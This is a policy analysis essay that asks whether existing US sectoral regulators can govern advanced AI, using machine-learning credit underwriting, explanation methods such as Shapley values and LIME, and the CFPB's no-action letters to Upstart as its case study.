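# Do Existing Sectoral Regulators Have the Tools to Govern Advanced AI? The Evidence from Machine-Learning Lending

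## What would it mean for existing regulators to have the tools?

The United States has no general regulator for artificial intelligence (AI). Congress has instead set up sectoral regulators, agencies that each oversee one industry or activity. The Food and Drug Administration clears medical devices, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes safety standards for cars, and several agencies share the oversight of banks and lenders. When a hospital, a carmaker or a bank adopts AI, the agency that already oversees it has some power over how the AI is used, even if Congress did not have AI in mind when it passed the agency's statute.

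One view in AI policy is that these powers are enough, so Congress does not need to pass an AI statute or create an AI agency. Consumer lending is a good place to test that view. Lenders were scoring applicants with statistical models long before AI policy was widely discussed. In the 2010s, some of them moved to machine learning, in which software learns patterns from past data instead of following rules written by a person. Since 2017, federal financial agencies have responded with letters, guidance, inspections, lawsuits and rules.

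### The claim and who makes it

The case for existing regulators begins with the fact that US statutes generally forbid conduct, such as refusing a loan because of the applicant's race, and seldom mention the means. A lender breaks the same law whether it discriminates by formula or by hand, so a new technology does not by itself create a legal gap. An agency that has spent decades on credit also knows the firms and the usual abuses, and it can act today. A new AI agency would need years to hire staff and learn each industry, and a bank would then face two regulators over the same decision.

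In April 2023 the heads of four federal enforcement agencies made the legal half of this argument. The agencies were the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes and enforces the federal rules on consumer credit; the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division; the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, by Chopra, Clarke and colleagues, states that existing legal powers cover automated systems just as they cover any other practice. Its examples include the CFPB telling lenders that a model's complexity or novelty was no defence for breaking credit law, and the FTC making firms destroy algorithms built on data they should never have collected.

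The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, asked seven federal financial regulators whether they had enough authority to supervise AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that officials at most of them also considered their statutory authority generally sufficient at the time. Agencies are not neutral judges of their own competence, but industry groups told GAO much the same, while asking for clearer guidance on how to explain a model's decisions. The exception among the regulators was the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), whose officials said they lacked a power the bank regulators have.

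A White House with very different aims from those of the 2023 officials has since backed the same agencies. The *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the White House published in March, recommends that Congress "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and instead support AI applications in particular sectors through regulators with subject expertise and industry-led standards. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, which a few developers make and people use across many industries, the framework recommends that Congress ensure national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand the models.

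That position has shifted. An executive order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the work on secure deployment of frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. By July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), officials were considering an independent body to vet such models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. In September the president posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. After the November midterms, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, described a new Congress inclined toward heavy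 regulation and an administration that prefers light regulation and can veto legislation.

Supporters of stricter regulation also argue that agencies already have many relevant powers, but say they leave them unused. In 2020 the White House budget office told agencies to list their statutory powers over AI, and only the Department of Health and Human Services replied in detail. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and the policy group Governing for Impact then identified such powers for a sample of agencies. *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues, June 2024) makes more than 80 recommendations. It draws on a line from Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC: "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

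Phillips and Conner's chapter on finance in *Financial Regulatory Agencies* covers 11 sources of authority. They argue that under credit discrimination law alone, the CFPB could order lenders to review their models periodically, forbid them to buy scores from models that nobody can explain, and require them to employ people who understand AI. Klarman and Conner (2024) went further in *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law*, suggesting that the government designate the big cloud providers as systemically important to finance, which would put Amazon, Microsoft and Google under Federal Reserve supervision.

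It is unclear how many of these ideas would survive a lawsuit. Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues did not assess the litigation risk, and in the month they published, the Supreme Court ended the doctrine under which judges deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues still want new AI legislation, and Klarman and Conner concede that the executive actions on their list would not be enough on their own.

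Defenders of existing law make claims of different strengths. The 2023 officials argued that the law applies to AI. The think tanks argue that agencies could do much more with it. The White House recommendations go furthest, since they rule out a new rulemaking body, and they leave frontier models largely to other parts of government. Evidence that a law applies to a lender's model does not show that an agency can find a violation, prove it and stop it.

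### One loan application

Underwriting is deciding whether to lend to someone and at what price. Suppose a warehouse worker applies online for a three-year, $10,000 loan to pay off her credit cards. A lender using a traditional scorecard would give her points for a few facts, such as the length of her credit history, her missed payments and the share of her card limits in use, then compare the total with a cut-off. Anyone with the scorecard can see where she lost points.

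A lender that uses machine learning starts with its past loans. Its developers might take 500,000 of them, with several hundred facts about each borrower and a record of who repaid, and run software that builds small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The resulting model estimates a new applicant's probability of default. The effect of one fact can depend on others, so a short credit history might count heavily against someone who has just changed jobs and barely at all against someone with four years of unbroken rent payments. GAO reports that lenders now use rent and utility records, among other data, to judge people who have no credit score.

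Suppose the model estimates the worker's probability of default at 14 per cent. If the lender earns $900 on a repaid loan, after its own costs, and loses $6,000 on a default, its expected result is 0.86 × $900 − 0.14 × $6,000, a loss of $66, so it refuses her. It would break even at a probability of about 13 per cent. At an estimate of 10 per cent, it would expect to make $210 and would lend.

Her protection comes mainly from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA). The act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance. It also entitles her to a statement of reasons for the refusal. The CFPB implements the act through Regulation B, which requires the lender to send her an adverse action notice with the specific reasons. The lender's model, made of several hundred decision trees,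 outputs the figure of fourteen per cent but no reasons for it.

Different agencies inspect different kinds of lenders. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation split supervision of state-chartered banks, and the NCUA oversees credit unions. The CFPB examines banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and certain nonbank lenders, for compliance with consumer law. An online lender outside those categories must still obey ECOA, but a federal examiner may never inspect it.

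### Seven tools, from a speech to a statute

Agencies and Congress can act on the worker's case, and thousands like it, in several ways. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, with approximate times.

| Tool | Whom it binds | Time needed | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, blog post or joint statement | Nobody | Days or weeks | The agency, whenever it likes |
| Guidance | Generally nobody, though firms often follow it | Weeks or months | The agency, quickly; Congress; sometimes a court |
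| No-action letter | No outsider; it states the agency's intentions towards one company | Months | The agency; it may also expire |
| Examination | The firm under inspection | Weeks or months | The supervisor, who can close or withdraw a finding |
| Enforcement action | The firm that the order or judgment names | Months or years | A court; the agency, by ending its own order early |
| Regulation | Every firm within its scope, and the agency | Often more than a year | The agency, by repeating the procedure; a court; Congress |
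| Statute | Everyone within its scope, agencies included | Years, if it passes at all | Congress; a court, on constitutional grounds |

The 2023 joint statement belongs in the top row. Its signatories wrote in a closing note that it creates no new rights or obligations and that nobody can enforce it.

Guidance is an agency's published reading of the law, and the CFPB used it in May 2022 and September 2023 to tell lenders how the duty to give reasons applies to complex models. Guidance is attractive because it is fast. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) explains that federal law exempts guidance from the public notice and comment required for regulations, so an agency can issue it with less effort and revoke it just as easily. Lawyers disagree about whether some interpretive rules, one form of guidance, can bind anyone. Firms may feel pressure to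 comply regardless, because the agency that issues the guidance also inspects and sues them.

In a no-action letter, the agency tells a named company that it does not intend to act against specified conduct as long as stated conditions hold. The agency can ask for data in return. Private plaintiffs and other agencies can still sue.

In an examination, which takes place out of public view, a supervisor inspects a firm's records, systems and models, and can direct the firm to change them. The NCUA, for instance, wrote to a credit union about weak controls on an AI program that approved loans instantly without checking income. If a firm does not fix a problem, or the breach is serious, the agency can move to enforcement, which is slower but public and can cost the firm money. Phillips and Conner cite the CFPB's $2.7 million fine on Hello Digit, a savings app whose automated transfers led to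 overdraft charges for its users.

A regulation has the force of law. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) explains that an agency issuing one must generally publish a proposal, take comments, answer the significant ones and wait at least 30 days after publishing the final text before the rule takes effect. Repeal takes the same steps. The agency must also give good reasons for the change, address the factual findings that supported the old rule and consider the interests of people who relied on it. Congress can overturn a rule faster, by an expedited vote under the Congressional Review Act.

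Statutory authority is the hardest tool for regulators to get. In 2015 GAO recommended that Congress consider letting the NCUA examine the technology companies that serve credit unions, but by February 2025 Congress had still not granted that authority.

The worker's right to a statement of reasons rests on several of these levels. If the CFPB withdrew its guidance, ECOA and Regulation B would still require the lender to send her a notice with specific reasons. The withdrawal would remove the agency's public explanation of what counts as a specific reason when the decision came from a model made of several hundred decision trees.

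### Five tests for a regulator

A credit model uses facts about an applicant to produce one number for one purpose, and within three years the lender knows whether the borrower repaid. Frontier models produce text, computer code and much else for any purpose a user brings, so no single outcome shows whether the model worked. One large bank told GAO that hallucinations, meaning convincing but false output, are a key reason why banks keep generative AI out of credit underwriting. A bank may still use a model to summarise customer calls while someone else uses the same model to look for security holes in software. Concerns can also arise outside regulated industries. Officials were alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, and Claims Journal reports that in June 2026 the government imposed export controls that led the company to disable two models temporarily. Export controls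 are a tool of trade and security policy that bank and credit regulators have no power to use.

Five tests apply to both kinds of model.

An agency has legal reach if its statute covers the firm whose choices matter. Credit unions seldom have the resources to build AI systems and often buy them from vendors. The NCUA can inspect the credit union but not the vendor, whereas bank regulators may examine certain outside services as if the bank performed them itself.

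Access to information is another tool. The worker sees one letter, but an examiner can ask how the lender built the model and how it treats whole groups of applicants. How far that access extends is debatable. Phillips and Conner repeatedly recommend that examiners be able to review source code and how firms acquire their data, which suggests that they did not take such access for granted.

A regulator also needs a standard precise enough for a firm and an examiner to agree on whether a model complies. Without one, an examiner who has access to a firm's documents still can't determine compliance. The NCUA's written guidance on managing model risk dates from 2016 and covers only models of interest-rate risk, although credit unions now also use models for underwriting and fraud detection.

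Regulators also need staff who can apply the standard. Examiners who do not understand a model may miss a real fault or object to a model that is sound. Three private organisations told GAO they feared objections to sound models.

The last test is staying power, meaning whether a tool will outlive the officials who chose it. An agency's independence used to be one of the usual reasons to expect that it would. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president could lawfully dismiss an FTC commissioner without cause, overturning a 1935 precedent (NPR, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). The Berkeley law professor Gadinis concludes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. The ruling changed less for the CFPB, because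 presidents have been able to dismiss its director at will since 2020. Staying power now has to come mostly from the form of the tool, which favours those in the bottom rows of the table.

### Why lending is a favourable case

Few industries start with as much regulatory infrastructure as lending. Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs the data that lenders buy, in 1970 and ECOA four years later, so agencies and courts had decades to interpret both laws before machine learning arrived. Banks need a charter to operate, which gives the chartering agency leverage over them. Supervisors also keep resident examiners at the largest banks to follow the same institution all year. Regulators can count outcomes because borrowers repay or default and lenders approve or refuse applications.

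Because lending regulators have these advantages, their failure would be stronger evidence than their success. If they could not govern credit models, the claim that existing regulators have the tools would look weak for sectors with fewer advantages. Success would carry over only to places with similar conditions, and a company that trains a general-purpose model has no charter or resident examiner.

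Two things complicate the comparison. First, the CFPB has been the subject of partisan dispute since Congress created it in 2010, so a tool that disappeared may have worked well until the agency's leadership changed. Second, oversight varies among lenders. A national bank and a small online lender can run similar models under the same anti-discrimination law, but only the bank has on-site examiners.

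## Can a lender be made to explain a decision that a machine-learning model took?

The lender must now turn the warehouse worker's 14 per cent estimate into reasons for refusing her.

### What the lender has to tell her

Congress added this duty to ECOA in 1976, two years after passing the act. The legal history in the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) gives two purposes for it. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reason can work on their credit or correct a mistake in their file.

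Regulation B sets the procedure. The Federal Reserve Board was responsible for it until 2011, when the power to write the rules passed to the CFPB. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) reissued it without new substantive obligations. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the worker of its decision. Its letter must either give specific reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be the principal ones. A lender can't satisfy the rule by writing that she fell short of its internal standards or scored too low, so citing the figure of 14 per cent would not be enough.

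The CFPB's official interpretation of the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the lender's reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not omit a principal factor, even one whose link to repayment would confuse the applicant, such as the age of her car. But it does not have to explain how or why a factor hurt her application, so it can list "length of residence" without adding that she moved in too recently. The comment also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

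They give two examples of how to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the cut-off, or with the average for all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. Suppose a scorecard gives the worker 15 points for the length of her credit history and 30 for her use of card limits, while people at or just above the cut-off average 40 and 35. She is 25 points behind on history and 5 behind on card use, so history comes first. The lender may use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

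That works because a scorecard awards separate points for each fact, unlike a model made of several hundred decision trees. A lender also cannot easily get its letter cleared in advance, because the CFPB's *Supplement I to Part 1002* (2014) rules out official interpretations that approve a lender's own forms or statements.

### How the CFPB read the duty

In July 2020 the CFPB published *Innovation spotlight*, a blog post on notices and machine learning. The post stressed that the existing rules already gave lenders "built-in flexibility", because a lender could choose its own list of reasons and did not have to explain how a factor related to creditworthiness. The law firm Orrick reported on the post two days later in a bulletin, *CFPB seeking innovation in adverse action notices when using artificial intelligence* (2020).

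In the same post, the CFPB listed three areas it still wanted to explore: how to determine the principal reasons, how accurate the explanation methods were for complex models, and how to describe the results in words applicants would understand. The two example methods in the interpretations dated from 1982, and the CFPB acknowledged that lenders might be unsure how to apply them to current models. Companies could apply to test new kinds of notice under programmes that offered some legal protection.

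In May 2022, under a new director, Rohit Chopra, the CFPB issued Circular 2022-03, which dealt with the harder case of a model so complex that the lender cannot identify accurate reasons for its decisions. The CFPB said the lender must still give accurate reasons, and so may not use such a model. In an endnote, it added that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models".

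Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action*, another law firm's bulletin, called the circular's tone ominous compared with that of the 2020 post. The CFPB also added a disclaimer to the old post, warning that its description of the requirements was incomplete. But the change was mostly one of emphasis. The 2020 post had also told lenders that they must accurately describe the factors they used, which already ruled out any model that could not yield accurate reasons.

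The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed how lenders word their reasons for a decision. Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons, and its appendix already forbade lenders that use unusual data from simply ticking the nearest one. The CFPB gives the example of a lender that looks only at bank references, which should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The circular applied this principle to newer data. If a model turns someone down because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods.

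None of the three documents bound lenders. The 2022 circular, as published in the Federal Register (2022), describes such circulars as general statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on outside parties and create no enforceable rights. The CFPB used them to instruct its own staff and addressed them to all other enforcers of consumer finance law, including state attorneys general and the bank regulators. A court would have judged a lender under ECOA and Regulation B, whose notice requirements remain in force although the CFPB has since withdrawn the circulars.

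### From the model to the letter

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) describes two steps a lender takes to explain a refusal based on a model's prediction. The lender identifies which of the applicant's facts drove the prediction, then translates them into reason codes, the industry's term for the phrases that go on the refusal notice. Some refusals don't require the first step. For example, a lender that automatically rejects anyone with a bankruptcy on file must give the bankruptcy as the reason.

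With machine learning, the answer to the first step depends on how the lender measures a fact's contribution. Take a toy model with three yes-or-no facts. A means that the applicant recently changed jobs, B that she missed a payment last year, and C that she has a short credit history. Each is 1 if true and 0 if not, and the model computes

risk = 8A + 12B + 10AC

A short history therefore adds 10 points of risk for someone who has just changed jobs and nothing for anyone else. The worker has all three marks against her and scores 30. The lender compares her with a reference applicant who has none and scores 0, so it has to divide the 30 points among the three marks.

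The simplest method starts from the reference applicant and introduces each fact separately. The job change alone adds 8 points, the missed payment 12 and the short history 0, so the missed payment ranks first. But these figures total 20 because they omit the 10 points that appear only when the job change and the short history occur together.

Shapley values avoid this. They take their name from Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician who worked out in the early 1950s how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. In a credit model, the facts take the place of the people. Let v(S) be the model's output when the facts in a set S have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference applicant's. With n facts in total, the Shapley value of fact i is

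φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of facts in S. In words, the lender adds the facts one by one in every possible order, notes how much the risk moves when fact i goes in, and takes the average.

The three facts can be added in six orders. The job change adds 8 in the three orders where it comes before the short history and 18 in the three where it comes after, because the combined effect of the two is then included. Its average is 13. The missed payment adds 12 in every order. The short history adds 10 when it comes after the job change and 0 when it comes before, for an average of 5. The three averages add up to 30, and the job change now ranks first.

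There is also a third calculation, which starts from the worker as she is and switches off one fact at a time.

| Fact | Added alone to the reference applicant | Shapley value | Removed alone from the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: recent job change | 8 | 13 | 18 |
| B: missed payment | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| C: short credit history | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 40 |

All three columns are correct arithmetic on a model that anyone can read. They differ because they measure different things, not because the model is a black box. If the lender's cut-off were 15, the last column would matter most to the worker. Without the job change she would score 12 and get the loan, but without the missed payment she would still score 18, and without the short history 20. A letter that listed the missed payment first would direct her to a factor that would not have changed the decision by itself.

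The choice of reference applicant matters as much. Suppose the lender compares her with someone who has also just changed jobs but has neither of the other marks, and who scores 8. The Shapley values are now 12 for the missed payment, 10 for the short history and 0 for the job change, which drops out of the explanation. The interpretations allow a lender to use either people near the cut-off or all applicants as the reference group, and those groups can differ in this way.

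The amount of calculation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Three facts make eight combinations, but 652 inputs make about 10^196, so software usually estimates the values from a sample, although faster exact methods exist for decision trees. The best-known package is SHAP. A rival, LIME, makes small changes to the applicant's data, records how the model responds and fits a simple linear formula to the results.

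Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025), a white paper from a company that sells underwriting software, claims that Shapley-based methods do not rely on approximations of the model. This seems to contradict the CFPB's endnote. Zest AI has a point, because a Shapley calculation queries the lender's actual model, while LIME builds a second model to approximate it. But even an exact Shapley value is a summary. The 13 points for the job change do not show that 5 of them came from the combination of the job change and a short history.

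### Testing the tools

Blattner and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether such tools find the right reasons. The study was a project of FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre, and two Stanford professors, with funding from JPMorgan Chase, a Mastercard centre and Flourish Ventures. Seven companies that sell explanation tools took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Five completed the task of naming reasons for refusals, and the researchers added four versions of the open-source tools. The researchers did not link results to named companies.

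The researchers trained models on credit bureau records of people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012, to predict serious delinquency within two years. Two simple models used 44 inputs, and two complex ones, a set of decision trees and a larger neural network, used all 652. The researchers then drew 3,000 applicants whose estimated probability of default was above 10 per cent, treated them as refused, and used each tool to identify the four inputs that contributed most to each refusal.

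Nobody knows the true reasons for a complex model's output, so the study relied on two indirect tests. In the first, the researchers looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused person on the four named inputs. If those inputs drove the refusal, the model should refuse that applicant too. In the second, they changed the four inputs, mostly in the applicant's favour, and measured how far the estimated risk fell. They also ran both tests on four inputs picked at random, as a benchmark.

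On the complex models, the tools that ranked inputs by how much each raised the applicant's risk, according to SHAP, did best. Only 4 per cent of their lookalikes would have been approved, against 33 per cent with random inputs. The tools that used LIME were barely better than chance, at 28 per cent. Two other tools used SHAP but ranked inputs by the size of the effect whatever its direction, so something in the applicant's favour could appear as a reason for refusing her. Their figures were between 15 and 24 per cent. The gaps between tools were much smaller on the simple models.

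A lender could therefore buy a commercial product, send letters listing four reasons each, and not notice that the reasons were wrong for many applicants. But it would not have to spend much to do better, since the free tools performed about as well as the commercial ones.

The other test gave less encouraging results. With the best group of tools, changing all four inputs cut the estimated probability of default by about 4 percentage points on average, and only 13 per cent of the refused applicants would then have been approved. Some of the 3,000 had started far from the cut-off. Blattner and colleagues also point out that inputs overlap. A model may include separate measures of mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, and improving one alone does little. The good tools often disagreed about which of these to name, but most of the disagreement disappeared when the researchers grouped related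 inputs.

"Late mortgage payments" is probably a more reliable reason to give in the notice than "payments 60 days late", because good tools agree on it, but the 2023 circular pressed lenders to be more specific. A lender can meet both aims if it groups inputs by what they measure and avoids labels so broad that they hide the cause. Deciding how broad a label can be takes judgement, and the regulation gives little help.

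The companies also had to find changes that could plausibly get each refused applicant approved within a year. ECOA does not require this, but most people would want it from a refusal letter. For complex models, the proposed changes were often not enough to get the applicant approved unless they were very numerous or too large to be practical.

The study did not examine the letter itself. The credit bureau had required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs, so nobody could test how well the tools' output translates into reason codes. The models were also less refined than those a lender would use. The indirect tests can show that one tool does better than another, or better than chance, but not that the four reasons it gives are the true ones.

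A language model could draft a clear, polite letter from a list of factors, but it would not make it simpler to identify the factors that drove a decision. If a lender asked the language model to decide the loan and then explain itself, the explanation would be fluent, but the lender would still have to show that the factors it named had driven the decision. A notice that gave a hallucinated reason would violate Regulation B.

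### A duty without a technical standard

The 1976 amendment and Regulation B already impose the same duty to give reasons whatever model a lender uses, so no new statute was necessary.

The standard for an accurate reason is much less settled. The regulation and the circulars do not specify a reference group for complex models, a way to divide up combined effects, or a level of error that an examiner should reject. In 2022 the CFPB told lenders to validate their explanations but, as Blattner and colleagues note, did not specify how. On the toy model, one lender could put the job change first and another the missed payment, and an examiner would struggle to show that either had broken the rule.

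One argument for leaving the method open is that the 1982 examples assume each factor has its own score, so a rule making them compulsory would have become outdated. An agency could avoid that problem by requiring a test of results. Lenders would run something like the lookalike test on their own refusals, compare the outcome with random inputs and keep the results for examiners. This would identify the weakest tools in the study without dictating which software to buy. FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* likewise concludes that regulatory guidance could encourage more consistent and responsible use of the tools.

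The CFPB had the power to do this, since it writes Regulation B. In 2020 it said that lessons from its test programmes might support amending the regulation or its interpretations. The two circulars that followed amended neither, and the interpretations still give lenders the same two examples from 1982.

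## What did the no-action letters to Upstart achieve?

When the CFPB invited companies in 2020 to test new kinds of refusal notice under legal protection, it had been running a similar experiment with Upstart for nearly three years. Upstart, an online lender, used a machine-learning model to approve and price personal loans. CFPB staff had stated that they did not intend to act against Upstart over the model, and Upstart sent the agency information about it every quarter. The arrangement ended in June 2022.

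### A model with more than 800 variables

Upstart runs a platform on which banks, credit unions and other lenders make loans. Each lender sets its own minimum requirements, fees and target loss rate. Within those limits, Upstart's model decides whether to approve an applicant, how much she may borrow and at what interest rate. In its application for a second letter, Upstart (2020) described a model that used more than 800 variables and was trained on more than 9 million repayment events. All the lenders share the model, so loans made by one bank affect the estimates for another bank's customers.

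The variables include ordinary credit-file data and the applicant's education and employment history. Upstart argued that credit scores predict repayment less well for people with short credit histories, and that most large lenders want at least three years of history. The warehouse worker could have a short history herself. If her education record lowered her estimated probability of default from 14 to 10 per cent, the lender in the earlier example would approve her.

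ECOA does not forbid lenders to consider education, but schooling differs on average between racial groups, so a model that never sees an applicant's race can still reject applicants of one race at a higher rate. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Under statutes that cover it, such a practice is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate need that no less harmful practice would meet. Upstart listed disparate impact among the risks of its model. It also complained that regulators expected lenders to run statistical tests but had declined to say what results would suggest a violation.

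### The 2017 letter

The policy that the CFPB (2016) adopted that February allowed staff to write a no-action letter for an innovative product that promised substantial benefit to consumers, if there was substantial uncertainty about how the law applied to it. The agency meant such letters to be rare. According to its revised *Policy on No-Action Letters* (2019), it had expected one to three usable applications a year and issued a single letter in nearly three years.

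Upstart received that letter, which had a three-year term, on 14 September 2017. CFPB staff stated that they had "no present intention" of recommending action against Upstart under ECOA and Regulation B over its model for personal loans (CFPB, 2017). An appendix qualified the letter heavily. Staff could revoke it at any time and for any reason. It did not bind the CFPB, and staff did not intend any court or other agency to defer to it. Staff took no position on whether the model was lawful, and if Upstart broke its commitments, they could recommend action over its past conduct too.

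*CFPB's First No-Action Letter*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, called the benefits of the policy a "slender reed" and pointed out that the letter never mentions disparate impact, although Upstart had given that as its reason for needing a letter. Another lender with a similar model could not learn from the letter which test results would be acceptable.

The CFPB gained more from the exchange. Upstart agreed to share the results of its tests on discrimination and access to credit, to promptly report any investigation or private lawsuit, and to notify the agency before new variables became eligible for use in the live model. Upstart was not a bank, and Davis Wright Tremaine could not find a category of nonbank lender subject to CFPB examination that clearly included it. The letter therefore gave the agency regular information from a company it might otherwise have had no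 right to inspect.

### What Upstart reported in 2019

In August 2019 the CFPB published highlights of the results in a blog post, *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart had compared the model it used to make loans with a hypothetical traditional model on its own pool of applicants. The traditional model used ordinary application and credit-file variables and no machine learning, and Upstart had first tested it for compliance with anti-discrimination law.

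Upstart's model approved 27 per cent more applicants than the traditional one, and the average annual percentage rate (the yearly cost of a loan, including certain fees) on approved loans was 16 per cent lower. Near-prime applicants, those with credit scores from 620 to 660, were approved about twice as often. People under 25 were 32 per cent more likely to be approved. People with incomes under $50,000 were only 13 per cent more likely to be approved, about half the overall increase, although the programme was meant to widen access to credit.

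Upstart's 2020 application gives results for two years, again measured against a traditional model:

| Upstart's model compared with a traditional model | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals, all applicants | 27% more | 44% more |
| Average APR, all applicants | 3.57 percentage points lower | 4.79 points lower |
| Approvals, near-prime applicants | 95% more | 105% more |
| Average APR, near-prime applicants | 5.42 points lower | 6.93 points lower |

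These are large effects, but Upstart ran the simulations itself and the CFPB did not replicate them. Upstart also built the benchmark, which its application describes as models that combined its own approximation of credit-score variables with a few others, such as monthly income, debt-to-income ratio and the number of recent credit inquiries. A bank with a scorecard better than this benchmark would gain less from switching. The highlights also give no default rates, and extra approvals help borrowers only if they can repay. Upstart did report in 2020 that recent defaults had been at or below its predictions.

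Upstart's model also used both different data and a different method from the benchmark. To separate their effects, Upstart would have needed two more models, one applying machine learning to traditional data and one applying a traditional method to the wider data. Without those, nobody outside the company could tell whether the education variables contributed most of the 27 per cent gain or almost none of it. This matters for the legal question because, if machine learning on traditional data could have delivered most of the gain, a lender would have little need to score people's education.

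The discrimination result also needs careful reading. Upstart first checked whether its model produced larger gaps by race, ethnicity, sex or age than the traditional model did. If it did, Upstart was to check whether people with the same predicted risk defaulted at the same rate across groups. Upstart found no disparities that its confidential compliance plan required it to analyze further.

Comparing a new model with an old one can show that the new one is no worse, but the old one may already have a large approval gap between groups. Across the racial, ethnic and sex groups tested, approvals rose by 23 to 29 per cent. Suppose the traditional model approved 50 per cent of one group and 35 per cent of another, and both rates rose by 26 per cent, to 63 and 44 per cent. Both groups would be better off, but the gap between them would grow from 15 to 19 percentage points. A private monitor later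 found significant approval gaps for Black applicants.

### The 2020 letter

The CFPB replaced its no-action policy in September 2019. Staff had previously said only that they had no present intention of recommending an action, but under the new policy the agency itself committed not to bring one. Upstart received a second letter, under this policy, on 30 November 2020. For 36 months, it protected the company from CFPB action over discrimination under ECOA, over discouraging people from applying, and over unfair, deceptive or abusive practices.

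Cadwalader's *CFPB Issues No-Action Letter To Lending Platform's AI-Driven Underwriting Model* (2020), another law firm's summary, lists the ECOA provisions that the letter covered. The list does not include the duty to give refused applicants specific reasons, so Upstart's lenders had no more freedom than others in writing refusal notices.

The 2020 letter set stricter conditions than the 2017 one. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020), Upstart had to notify the CFPB before making significant changes to the model and periodically supply technical documentation. It had to test the model, and individual variables or groups of them, for adverse effects on protected groups and for accuracy within each group. It also had to research less discriminatory alternatives, meaning models that would meet its legitimate needs with smaller gaps between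 groups, and give the CFPB the code it used for this testing and research. Few lenders have accepted conditions like these without a lawsuit or a settlement.

Under the 2019 policy the CFPB issued letters more freely, but not for underwriting models. The CFPB's *Granted applications* page lists eight no-action letters and templates from six organisations, and only Upstart's two concerned machine-learning underwriting. The September 2019 letter to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development dealt with funding for housing counsellors (Venable, 2019). Others concerned small-dollar loans and help for homeowners behind on their mortgages, according to CUInsight's *CFPB takes action to help struggling homeowners seeking loss mitigation efforts*. The CFPB therefore tried its no-action tool on one company's credit model and had no second lender to compare it with.

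### Forty-four days

On 13 April 2022, Upstart notified the CFPB, as the 2020 letter required, that it planned to add many new variables to the model. The CFPB stated in its release on the case that it needed enough time to evaluate the changes rigorously.

On 27 May, 44 days after its notice, Upstart applied to shorten the letter's term to 18 months, which would end it on 30 May. In the application, quoted in Reg Report's *Bureau terminates lending firm's 'no action letter' over fair lending laws* (2022), Upstart cited the "rapid pace of change in credit markets" and warned that more urgent revisions were likely. The CFPB treated the application as a request to terminate the letter and granted it on 8 June.

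The timing was partly political. Banking Dive notes that three days before Upstart's request, the CFPB had opened a new innovation office that would move away from agreements with individual companies. Upstart mentioned this shift in its statement, along with the need to keep its risk models up to date. The company may have concluded that a letter the agency no longer valued was not worth a delay. But it also had another reason to act quickly, because a model trained on earlier years can misjudge borrowers when economic conditions change.

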